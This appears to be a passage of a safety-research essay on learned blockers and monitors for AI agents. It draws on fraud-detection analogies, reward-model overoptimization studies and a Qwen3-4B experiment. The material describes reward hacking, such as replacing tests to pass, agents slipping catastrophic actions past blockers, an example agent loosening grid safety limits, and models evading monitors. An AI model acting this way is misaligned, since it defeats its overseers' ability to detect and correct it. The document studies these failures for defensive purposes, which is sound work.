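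Companies that run fraud detectors confirm the decline but seldom report how fast it happens. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), by Microsoft staff and a co-author, reports that a fixed model did much worse on transactions from after its training period than on those from within it, but gives no weekly or monthly rate of decline. To counter the decline, the team gave the model recent fraud rates for each product, email domain and country, updated daily. At the same rate of false alarms, this caught about 2% more fraud for one business partner and 12% more for another. The team drew the test transactions at random from the same data as the training transactions, so these gains do not measure how well the model would perform in later months.

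How often operators retrain is indirect evidence of how quickly a fixed model falls behind. The payments company Stripe moved to training and evaluating new fraud models every day, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com write in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that hand-made rules can stop working shortly after investigators add them. Daily retraining shows that a company expects a fixed model to fall behind. However, large companies can retrain cheaply, so they may do it daily even if a day-old model is still useful.

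### Labels that arrive late or never

To retrain a classifier, an operator needs to know which of its decisions were wrong. Tax and colleagues describe how a fraud department finds out. A system that combines a learned model with rules written by investigators approves most transactions, blocks some, and sends others to the investigators. The few investigators can examine only a small share of transactions. If the system sends them too many false alarms, they tire and begin to overlook real fraud.

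Investigators label some transactions within minutes or days. The other labels come from outside the department, when a customer complains or a card issuer reports a problem. The most common of these is the chargeback, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reclaims the money from the shop. Mao and colleagues say chargebacks can take weeks or months to arrive. Tax and colleagues mention a remedy from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who train one model on the investigators' early labels and another on the late ones.

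Some transactions never get a confirmed label. If the system raises no alert and the cardholder doesn't notice the payment, the fraud stays in the records as a genuine sale. If the system blocks a transaction, the operator cannot confirm that it was fraud, because the purchase never happened. Customers whom the system has wrongly refused sometimes complain, which corrects a few of these cases. A new model trained on the system's refusals as if they were proven fraud would mostly learn to repeat the old model's mistakes.

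Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts and the detector stops 600. Of the 400 that pass, customers eventually report 300, and nobody notices the other 100. The operator calculates a miss rate of 33%, from 300 misses in 900 known attempts, but the true rate is 40%. In the first week, before most reports arrive, the measured miss rate is close to zero.

A learned blocker has the same defect, more severely. While the human oversees the agent, every proposed action gets a label. Once the human leaves, no investigator examines doubtful cases and no cardholder disputes the result. If the blocker stopped 600 of 1,000 catastrophic actions, its log would show 600 stops and no misses, because it would record the other 400 as ordinary safe actions.

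Some catastrophes are obvious once they happen. A crashed car leaves wreckage, and Saunders and colleagues noticed the Road Runner exploit because they were still counting deaths, much as chargebacks reveal fraud that a detector missed. But when a robot slowly damages a machine or a program leaks private records, the harm may not show up in anything that people count.

Fraud departments can check whether the transactions their model would refuse are really fraudulent by keeping a control group, a small random share of transactions that they approve regardless of the model's output. Tax and colleagues call the cost high, since the company deliberately lets fraud through, and discuss cheaper versions that approve doubtful transactions mainly where the expected loss is small. A blocker's designer could likewise let one vetoed action in a hundred go ahead, but would then be choosing to allow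 any true catastrophe among them. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem on interruptions has the same difficulty, since their supervisor must sometimes refrain from interrupting.

### Detecting drift with few labels

Sethi and Kantardzic looked for a way to detect adversarial drift without labelling all the data. Some earlier detectors signalled drift when the number of uncertain cases rose, on the assumption that new kinds of data would fall near the classifier's boundary. An opponent who has studied the classifier can avoid that region, so the classifier passes the malicious cases with high confidence and the detector does not signal drift.

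Their design splits the available features into two halves of roughly equal value and trains a separate model on each. The prediction model gives all the verdicts. The detection model gives none, so an opponent who learns from verdicts learns nothing about what it relies on. Someone who has adapted to the prediction model will often still look malicious to the hidden one, and the two will start to disagree. The system keeps a running average of disagreement:

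D_t = λD_{t−1} + (1 − λ)d_t

Here d_t is 1 if the models disagree on case t and 0 if they agree, and λ is slightly below 1. When D_t moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the system sends the next batch of cases to a person for labeling. If those labels confirm that accuracy has dropped, the system retrains both models.

The researchers tested this on four datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements made by humans and by bots. They simulated an opponent who probed the current classifier, attacked it, and began again after each repair, five times in all. Half the cases were malicious. The results below are averages over the four datasets.

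| Method | Accuracy | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 53% | 0% |
| Watch for uncertain cases | 61% | about 1% |
| Hidden model, same split of features kept | 92% | 6% |
| Hidden model, features split afresh at each repair | 94% | 5% |
| Label every case | 96% | 100% |

With about a twentieth of the labels, the hidden model scored within two to four points of the result with full labelling. The version that re-splits the features scored slightly better, but each new split exposes some previously hidden features, and an opponent might exploit this over several rounds.

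Sethi and Kantardzic prefer a simpler classifier, whose failures the operator can detect and repair, to one that uses every feature. They argue that a classifier using every feature is harder to evade at first but worse in the long run, because an opponent can eventually learn to match legitimate cases on all the features, and then retraining cannot separate the two. Their approach is sensible for an operator who can tolerate the failures. In their experiments with a single attack, the system collected 500 cases for labelling after each alarm, and about 250 of those would have been malicious.

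Rarity makes the problem harder. When 5% of cases were malicious and the system could label only 25 of 500 collected cases, choosing those 25 at random gave an F-measure of 0.66 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms). Choosing up to half of them from cases where the two models disagreed raised it to 0.84. If only one action in a thousand were catastrophic, a batch of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 catastrophic actions, so there would often be none to select, however careful the method.

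A hidden second model might still be useful beside a blocker, because an agent penalized only by the first model gets no training signal from the second. But both models would learn from the same record of vetoes. If the overseer never saw some kind of danger or labelled it wrongly, as happened with some frames in Road Runner, both models are likely to make the same mistake.

Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters also occasionally repeat old attempts to check whether the detector still catches them. A detector retrained only on last month's fraud may therefore miss older fraud that it used to catch. A fixed blocker avoids this problem. That matters because agents that forget, like those in Pong, also return to moves the blocker once stopped.

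### Where blocked fraud goes

A detector can succeed at its own task while criminals move to other targets. Mao and colleagues show this within a single set of products, where fraudsters were concentrating on one product on 1 March and had left it for another by 15 April.

National figures may show the same shift. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. According to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025 to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Total losses rose by 4%.

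Authorised fraud grew despite new rules that make payment firms reimburse its victims. The regulator's data (PSR, 2026) cover scam payments made within the UK over Faster Payments, the national system for quick transfers. The consumer group Which? (2026) points out that fraud rose most sharply for transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, which the rules do not cover. This is what would happen if scammers moved to uncovered payments because firms that must repay victims had a stronger reason to stop scams on covered ones.

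The published totals don't prove that criminals moved from one method to another, because UK Finance (2026) counts defrauded cards and accounts, not individual criminals. Investment scams rose by 40%, but Which? blames AI and lax online platforms for the growth in scams generally. The totals had moved the other way a year earlier, in 2024. *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (Which?, 2025) reports that cases of authorised fraud fell by 20%, which UK Finance credited to better detection and more careful customers. TechRound (2025) reported that fraud on remote card purchases climbed that year after several quiet years and pushed total card cases up by 15%.

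Whatever the cause, an operator who tracked only one kind of fraud in either year would have seen an improvement that the total did not show. The same can happen with a blocker trained on one kind of catastrophe. It may veto less often because the agent has become safe, or because the agent has moved to a related kind of harm that the overseer never thought to veto.

### Human opponents and trained agents

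British banks' security checks stopped 67 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal in 2024, according to TechRound. That is valuable to a bank, which can absorb the remaining third as a cost of business and reimburse some of the victims. But a blocker that stopped two thirds of catastrophes would not achieve what Saunders and colleagues wanted from it.

The two jobs also call for different thresholds. In the spam game, a filter that earns 1 for each correct verdict should stop a message when

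P(bad) / P(harmless) > (1 + F) / (1 + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. With F = 1,000 and M = 1, the filter should act only if it is at least 99.8% sure that a message is spam, which leaves spammers a great deal of room. Reverse the costs, as a blocker's designer might, and the blocker should act on a probability of just 0.2%. A blocker can therefore be far stricter than any spam filter, though strictness still does not catch a systematic miss that scores as safe.

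Human fraudsters also work under limits that a training run does not share. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) lists several. Each attempt needs a stolen card, which costs money and which the bank may block. An approved payment tells the fraudster little, because an investigator may still catch it later. Fraudsters cannot see some of the information the detector uses, such as the recent fraud rate at a particular shop terminal. Frequent retraining can also make what a fraudster learned last month out of date. Lunghi and colleagues note that an attacker with unlimited cards would escape several of these limits, but they doubt that anyone has so many.

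A training run comes close to that case. The agent loses almost nothing by trying again, faces no police, and gets the blocker's verdict within the same step. If the blocker stays fixed, what the agent learns about it remains valid. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten million chance of finding a profitable action that the detector or blocker misses. A fraudster with 500 cards has about a 0.005% chance of finding one. An agent that makes 16 million independent attempts, one for each frame before the Road Runner exploit appeared, has about an 80% chance.

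Real training is less thorough than this calculation implies, because an agent spends most of its time repeating what already works, so its attempts are far from independent. The agent also has no intent. A fraudster who hears of a weakness can reason about it, plan several steps ahead and tell others, whereas the Atari agents had to find each exploit by random exploration.

Fraudsters and agents also differ in what they do when blocked. A criminal whom a bank shuts out of one kind of fraud usually tries another kind rather than honest work. An agent does not seek catastrophes for their own sake, so engineers can reduce the pressure on a blocker by giving safe behaviour a higher reward, an option that banks do not have with fraudsters.

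## Reward-model overoptimization and what it predicts for a pass-or-block rule

A training run can make millions of attempts against a blocker, but that number alone doesn't show whether the search will reach a profitable miss, as premise 4 claims. In similar experiments on reward models, researchers found that optimizing a language model's answers against a reward model's score improves the answers at first and then makes them worse. A blocker only passes or stops an action, so these results apply to it in part.

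### Reward models and a gold standard

To build a reward model, engineers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred one a higher score. They can then use the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, engineers use the score as the reward to train the language model itself.

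Finding the point where the score stops tracking quality would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

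They measured optimization pressure by KL divergence, which compares the optimized policy π with the initial policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Here y is an answer drawn from π. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer that π₀ gave once in 1,000 times has moved log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

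KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore costs 5.9 nats.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so a limit in nats that suits one method may not suit the other. In the forum discussion of the paper, the researchers said they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

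### A curve that rises and falls

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Both coefficients depend on the proxy's size and training data. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

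| Answers compared, n | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. In this example, someone who watched only the proxy would keep selecting until the answers were no better than a single random one. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

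*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes an answer from the far end of an overoptimization curve. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer named no company and repeatedly said that companies should ensure compliance, transparency and integrity. Its proxy score was 7.1 and its gold score was −0.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that overoptimization differs from memorising training data because the model has become better at what the proxy measures.

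Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises true quality by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every apparent gain is real, and more selection never does harm. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

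As with a reward model, random errors in a blocker waste part of the selection, whereas systematic misses can make selection favor the actions the blocker is meant to stop. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. The initial model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third, which is the worst, 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but scores the worst one highest. It therefore looks informative on ordinary samples, yet strong optimization against it would mostly produce the worst answer.

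A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern of overoptimization across several training methods and model sizes. However, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that with some proxies, true quality can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, which counts against a common worry about capable agents. However, they tested only two sizes, and they warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose, as a future one might.

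The gold model also makes errors. One policy correctly answered "A sponge" when asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and got a gold score of 0.48, while a sentence about potholes got 0.55. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not any difference between the labels and what people want. Similar experiments on a blocker would miss every catastrophe that the overseer failed to veto.

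### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a proxy more robust, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL budget, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The proof uses a simple model with a large pool of possible answers, whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The initial policy selects answers independently of their rewards, so it receives the average reward.

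The first half of the proof concerns the KL budget. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to at most

K/t + tσ²/2

Choosing the best t gives a limit of σ√(2K). Very good answers are very rare in a normal distribution, and a policy can't favour them without increasing its KL divergence.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even with the exact rewards of the answers in the data, a policy could gain only about as much as the best of 2pM random draws, which is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Both limits apply, so the smaller one caps the gain. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of this cap. One way is to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers,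 which reveals their full ranking.

They then tested the dependence on M. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of them. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

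Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. Either way, the return on data is logarithmic. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data supports about twice the KL budget. Doubling the budget again would take 90 billion comparisons.

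The theorem limits the gain from optimization, but it does not prove that optimizing past that limit does harm. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so the law is untested for reinforcement learning. It also concerns average reward, whereas a blocker exists to stop rare disasters, so a designer can't use it to decide how many vetoes to collect. It does suggest that a longer record of vetoes will add much less safety against a hard search than its length implies.

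Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a harsher conclusion with similar mathematics. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for how good outcomes are. For the agent to be safe, the information in the proxy about people's true preferences must grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. The proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes because any single one will probably be out of the agent's reach. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them.

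Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, provides no information about the others. A learned blocker depends on the opposite assumption, that a veto in one situation provides information about many others. Their proxies also score only outcomes, while a blocker evaluates actions. The result is therefore a warning about what happens when generalization fails. They also prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with little information can be better than not optimizing at all if the pressure is low enough, which fits the rising part of the curve.

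### From a score to a verdict

How much of this applies to a blocker depends on how engineers use its danger score. If they subtract a multiple of the score from the agent's reward, the score acts as a reward model with its sign reversed, and the curves above should apply in full. The agent then gains by pushing the score from 0.29 down to 0.01, and training favours the actions whose danger the network most underestimates.

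If the blocker only passes or stops actions, the agent gains nothing by pushing its score past the threshold. Research on automatic checkers shows how this cutoff affects optimization. Engineers often train language models using a program that accepts or rejects each answer, for example by running tests on the model's code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A checker that accepts some wrong answers resembles a blocker that lets some catastrophic actions through.

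Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

so any two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had before training. If 1% of the accepted answers to a prompt were wrong at the start, 1% of them are still wrong at the end. In theory, then, a pass-or-fail rule does not draw the policy towards the checker's mistakes.

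Practical training can differ from this because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although the ten runs varied widely and half ended below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

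Accepting an answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on all problems, and rejecting it makes the network less likely to. This is another difference between a blocker's isolated and systematic misses. If the blocker stops most similar actions, the penalties for those actions also discourage the one it misses. If it passes a family of catastrophes, success with one encourages the others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes another way errors can grow. As wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted ones, they contribute more to each update, which can increase their share further.

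An agent restricted by a blocker also has a task reward, so two actions that pass seldom earn the same. If a miss earns G more than a safe action, the formula for π* multiplies the odds of the miss relative to the safe action by exp(G/β), which leaves them unchanged when G is zero. A miss that starts at odds of 1 to 100,000 becomes as likely as the safe action when G reaches about 11.5β. Training therefore selects for the miss only if G is positive, and for a given G it does so more strongly when β is smaller.

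Engineers meet the same problem when they use learned constraints in planning and design. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) reports that the best solution under a learned constraint frequently violates the true one. As with a pass-or-block rule, the optimizer does not try to maximize the constraint's output. It searches for the best point that the learned constraint allows, so even a small region allowed by mistake is enough to cause a violation if that point lies there.

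### Choosing the best of what passes

A simple calculation shows how selection by task reward can find a blocker's misses. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's candidate actions is catastrophic, that the blocker misses 1% of those, and that it raises no false alarms. About one passing candidate in 100,000 is then a catastrophe. Suppose also that a missed catastrophe earns more than every safe option. If the software compares n passing candidates and takes the one with the highest task reward, it chooses a catastrophe whenever the n candidates include one. The probability of this is

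1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| Passing candidates compared, n | KL in nats | Chance of choosing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | More than 99.99% |

Every row uses the same blocker, which stops 99% of catastrophes, and no part of the process optimizes for a lower danger score. The risk still grows almost in proportion to n until a catastrophe is nearly certain, because selecting for task reward picks out the few catastrophes that pass the blocker.

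These results assume that missed catastrophes earn higher rewards than safe actions. If both have the same reward distribution, the chance of selecting a catastrophe stays at 0.001% for every n. If missed catastrophes earn less, that chance falls as n grows.

An agent becomes more dangerous as it searches harder if its best option is a missed catastrophe. If it has excellent safe options, it can become safer, even when missed catastrophes beat the typical safe option. Suppose every missed catastrophe earns more than 99% of safe actions but less than the top 1%. The chance of choosing one rises to about 0.04% at n = 100, then falls far below where it started by n = 1,000, because a wider search almost always finds a safe action that earns more.

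Reinforcement learning can carry more or less risk than best-of-n. Training can find a miss once and keep it, whereas best-of-n has to find it again for every decision. A run with 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks makes 160,000 attempts, so at the starting rate the agent would produce a catastrophe that passes the blocker 1.6 times on average. The earlier GRPO calculation showed how strongly a single success can stand out within its group. But an agent's attempts are not independent draws, penalties can steer it away from a miss, and the effect of a single reinforced success can fade over thousands of other updates.

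Premise 4 is therefore plausible for misses common enough that the agent's initial behaviour would produce them during a training run. It is much less plausible for misses that require a long and unusual sequence of actions, because the agent gets no reward for completing part of the sequence.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

The most common reply to overoptimization is to keep the policy close to where it started. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, training then maximises

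E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The hope is that the proxy's errors are small for behaviour close to what it saw in training.

Tests of this penalty have been disappointing. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty did not improve the score at any given distance, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a learned judge, and the policies exploited the judge in much the same way at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results by resetting the reference policy during training. The true reward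 was significantly higher than with a single stage, which surprised the researchers because their analysis of the best policy predicted that resetting would be equivalent to using a weaker penalty.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the outcome depends on the tail of the proxy's error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for Goodhart's law in general. If the error is independent of true quality and has a light tail, meaning large errors are extremely rare, optimization under a KL penalty can still raise true quality without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward while staying almost identical to the initial policy and no better than it. Such a policy gives an answer with a huge reward t only a fraction c/t of the time. This adds about c to the average reward however large t is, while the KL divergence from the initial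 policy shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that their reward distributions had mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its answers would have diverged from the base model by more than 13 nats and gained only a few hundredths of a point of reward. They add that a bounded reward rules out the failure that heavy tails can cause.

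A blocker's verdict is bounded, so its score can't become enormous. KL limits are weak protection against catastrophes for another reason, which is that changing a rare behaviour costs very little KL. In the selection example, a policy could raise the rate of passing catastrophes from one in 100,000 to one in 100 and leave everything else as it was. That would cost

0.01 × log(1,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.06 nats

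per decision. Best-of-n spends 5.9 nats on the same increase because it also changes which safe actions win. A limit loose enough to let the agent learn its task would probably allow a thousandfold increase in catastrophes. A small KL divergence shows that the agent mostly behaves as it did before, but its rarest behaviour may have changed a great deal.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit for pass-or-fail training. If the checker accepts both right and wrong answers, the training record looks the same whichever of them are wrong, so no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer errors without risking fewer correct answers. This limit also applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verdicts. The correction Moya and colleagues propose relies on audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

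### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score only where they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this reduces overoptimization in the gold-reward set-up. The equivalent for a blocker is to run several blockers and allow an action only if all of them pass it.

In the selection example, two blockers that each miss 1% of catastrophes independently would together miss only 0.01%. Reaching a 63% chance of catastrophe would then take 10 million candidates rather than 100,000. If both blockers miss the same 1%, the second catches no additional catastrophes, but it still stops additional safe actions unless its false alarms fall on the same actions as the first's. Two blockers that each stop 5% of safe actions independently would together stop almost 10%.

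*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it, because all the members make some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically why: as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out but shared bias remains, and the policy ends up fitted to the biased average. Blockers trained on one overseer's vetoes would share that overseer's mistakes, so using separate overseers would probably help more than using separate networks.

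A designer can also build in pessimism by lowering the score of anything unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n and proves that it improves on ordinary selection, though only in a deliberately simplified model that is not meant to be realistic. A blocker that stopped unfamiliar actions might have caught the Road Runner agent at the top edge of the screen, where the picture looked different from usual. But an agent that is getting better at its task keeps reaching unfamiliar states, most of them harmless, so pessimism would stop many safe actions and slow the agent's learning. It would also miss a catastrophe that resembles the network's training data.

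### Reward models as constraints

Engineers can also set a limit on a learned score instead of maximising it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They used two proxy scores, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent, and treated an average of other text-quality measures as true quality. As training raised either proxy, true quality rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value when true quality peaked the proxy point. When they considered both proxies together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points.

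The most successful method kept the policy close to the original model while holding each proxy at its proxy point. It reached higher true quality than ordinary training and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

The method stops training from pushing a proxy past the point where it is useful. A pass-or-block rule already does this for the danger score, so the remaining pressure comes from the task reward, and a designer could limit that instead. Suppose the software in the selection example chose at random among passing candidates whose task reward was in the top tenth, rather than taking the best one. Catastrophes would make up about one in 10,000 of that group, so the chance of choosing one would be about 0.01% however many candidates the agent generated, but the agent would also give up its best safe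 actions.

Other methods constrain harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as training one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then maximising helpfulness while keeping the average predicted harm below a limit. A limit on the average suits frequent, minor harms better than catastrophes. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01, the constraint allows one catastrophe in every hundred answers. A later variant replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

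The usual training procedure for such constraints adjusts the weight on each one during training, and its guarantees cover only an average over the whole run, not the final policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible in practice, and instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. This bounds the violation of the learned constraint, but an action that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless still doesn't count as a violation.

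*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning* addresses error in the learned constraint. Its method guarantees that a solution satisfies the true constraint with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%, under a mild independence condition. This gives more assurance than a good test score, but 99% would still allow 10,000 violations in a million decisions, and an agent that adapts to the rule may break the independence condition.

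Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every approach they tried needs some access to the true objective. They found their proxy points by repeatedly measuring true quality until after it had peaked. For a chatbot, this means collecting some bad answers. To find where a blocker stops being reliable, engineers would have to let the agent search until catastrophes got through, which they could do safely only in a simulator.

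## Language models trained under a monitor

Engineers can safely let an agent search for a monitor's errors if the forbidden behaviour is only cheating on a programming exercise. In November 2026, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tasks with a loophole in the reward, while a monitor checked its answers for signs of cheating. Their study is the closest recent test of premise 1 because it compares monitors that make systematic errors with monitors that make random ones.

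### Three tasks with a loophole

Nobody prompted the model to cheat in any of the three tasks. In the coding task, the model earned 3 points if its program passed every test and 0.5 if the code compiled, but the program could replace the tests. In the medical task, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion. In the biography task, the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them.

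The researchers used GRPO and ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. A coding run lasted 400 steps of 256 answers each, or about 100,000 in total. Without a monitor, the model learned the coding exploit in all ten runs.

The researchers used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They trained the one for the coding task on examples of deception in unrelated tasks. A judge is a larger language model that scores each answer for cheating. Its instructions described cheating in general but did not mention the loophole. When a monitor flagged an answer, the researchers either deducted 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests, or excluded the answer from the training update.

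The penalty corresponds to a blocker's penalty, and screening is closest to a veto without a penalty. The match is loose because a blocker stops an action before it happens, whereas a monitor judges finished answers and changes only what the model learns from them. After a veto, the agent also learns from the replacement action, while the model learns nothing from a screened answer.

The standard of success differs even more. Saunders and colleagues would have counted a single exploit as a failure. Wong and colleagues counted a coding run as a failure only if exploits outnumbered correct answers or the model stopped producing useful answers. A model that solves a fifth of its problems gives about 50 correct answers per step, so a run could contain 40 exploits in every step and still pass.

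### Real monitors and random errors

In most coding runs that used an ordinary probe or judge as a penalty, the model still learned the exploit. Models trained under the judge were only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained under the probe were slightly worse. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models learned to evade monitors of their reasoning, answers or internal activity.

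The researchers then made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The errors had no pattern for the model to learn. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed the exploit at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the models learned at least as much programming. On test data before training, the probe had been right 76% of the time and the judge 86%.

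This supports the view that systematic misses matter more than average accuracy, but the comparison is imperfect because accuracy combines misses with false alarms. On the test data, the judge missed 33% of exploits and the probe 49%, while the 90% random monitor missed 10%, so it would have had an advantage even if the real monitors' errors had also been random. The 70% random monitor is a fairer match for the judge because it missed 30% of exploits. It did no worse than the judge, even though it wrongly flagged 30% of honest answers and the judge wrongly flagged 3.5%.

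The expected rewards show what a random monitor can deter. Under the 90% monitor, an exploit always earns 0.5 for code that compiles, and it keeps the other 3 points only when the monitor misses it:

0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.8

When the exploit began to spread, honest attempts solved the problem about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly penalizes a tenth of them, an honest attempt earns on average

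0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward on average, but this result depends on how often the model can solve the problem. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and for the 70% monitor.

| Type of attempt | Expected reward, 90% monitor | Expected reward, 70% monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, never succeeds | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Honest, succeeds 20% of the time | 0.80 | 0.20 |
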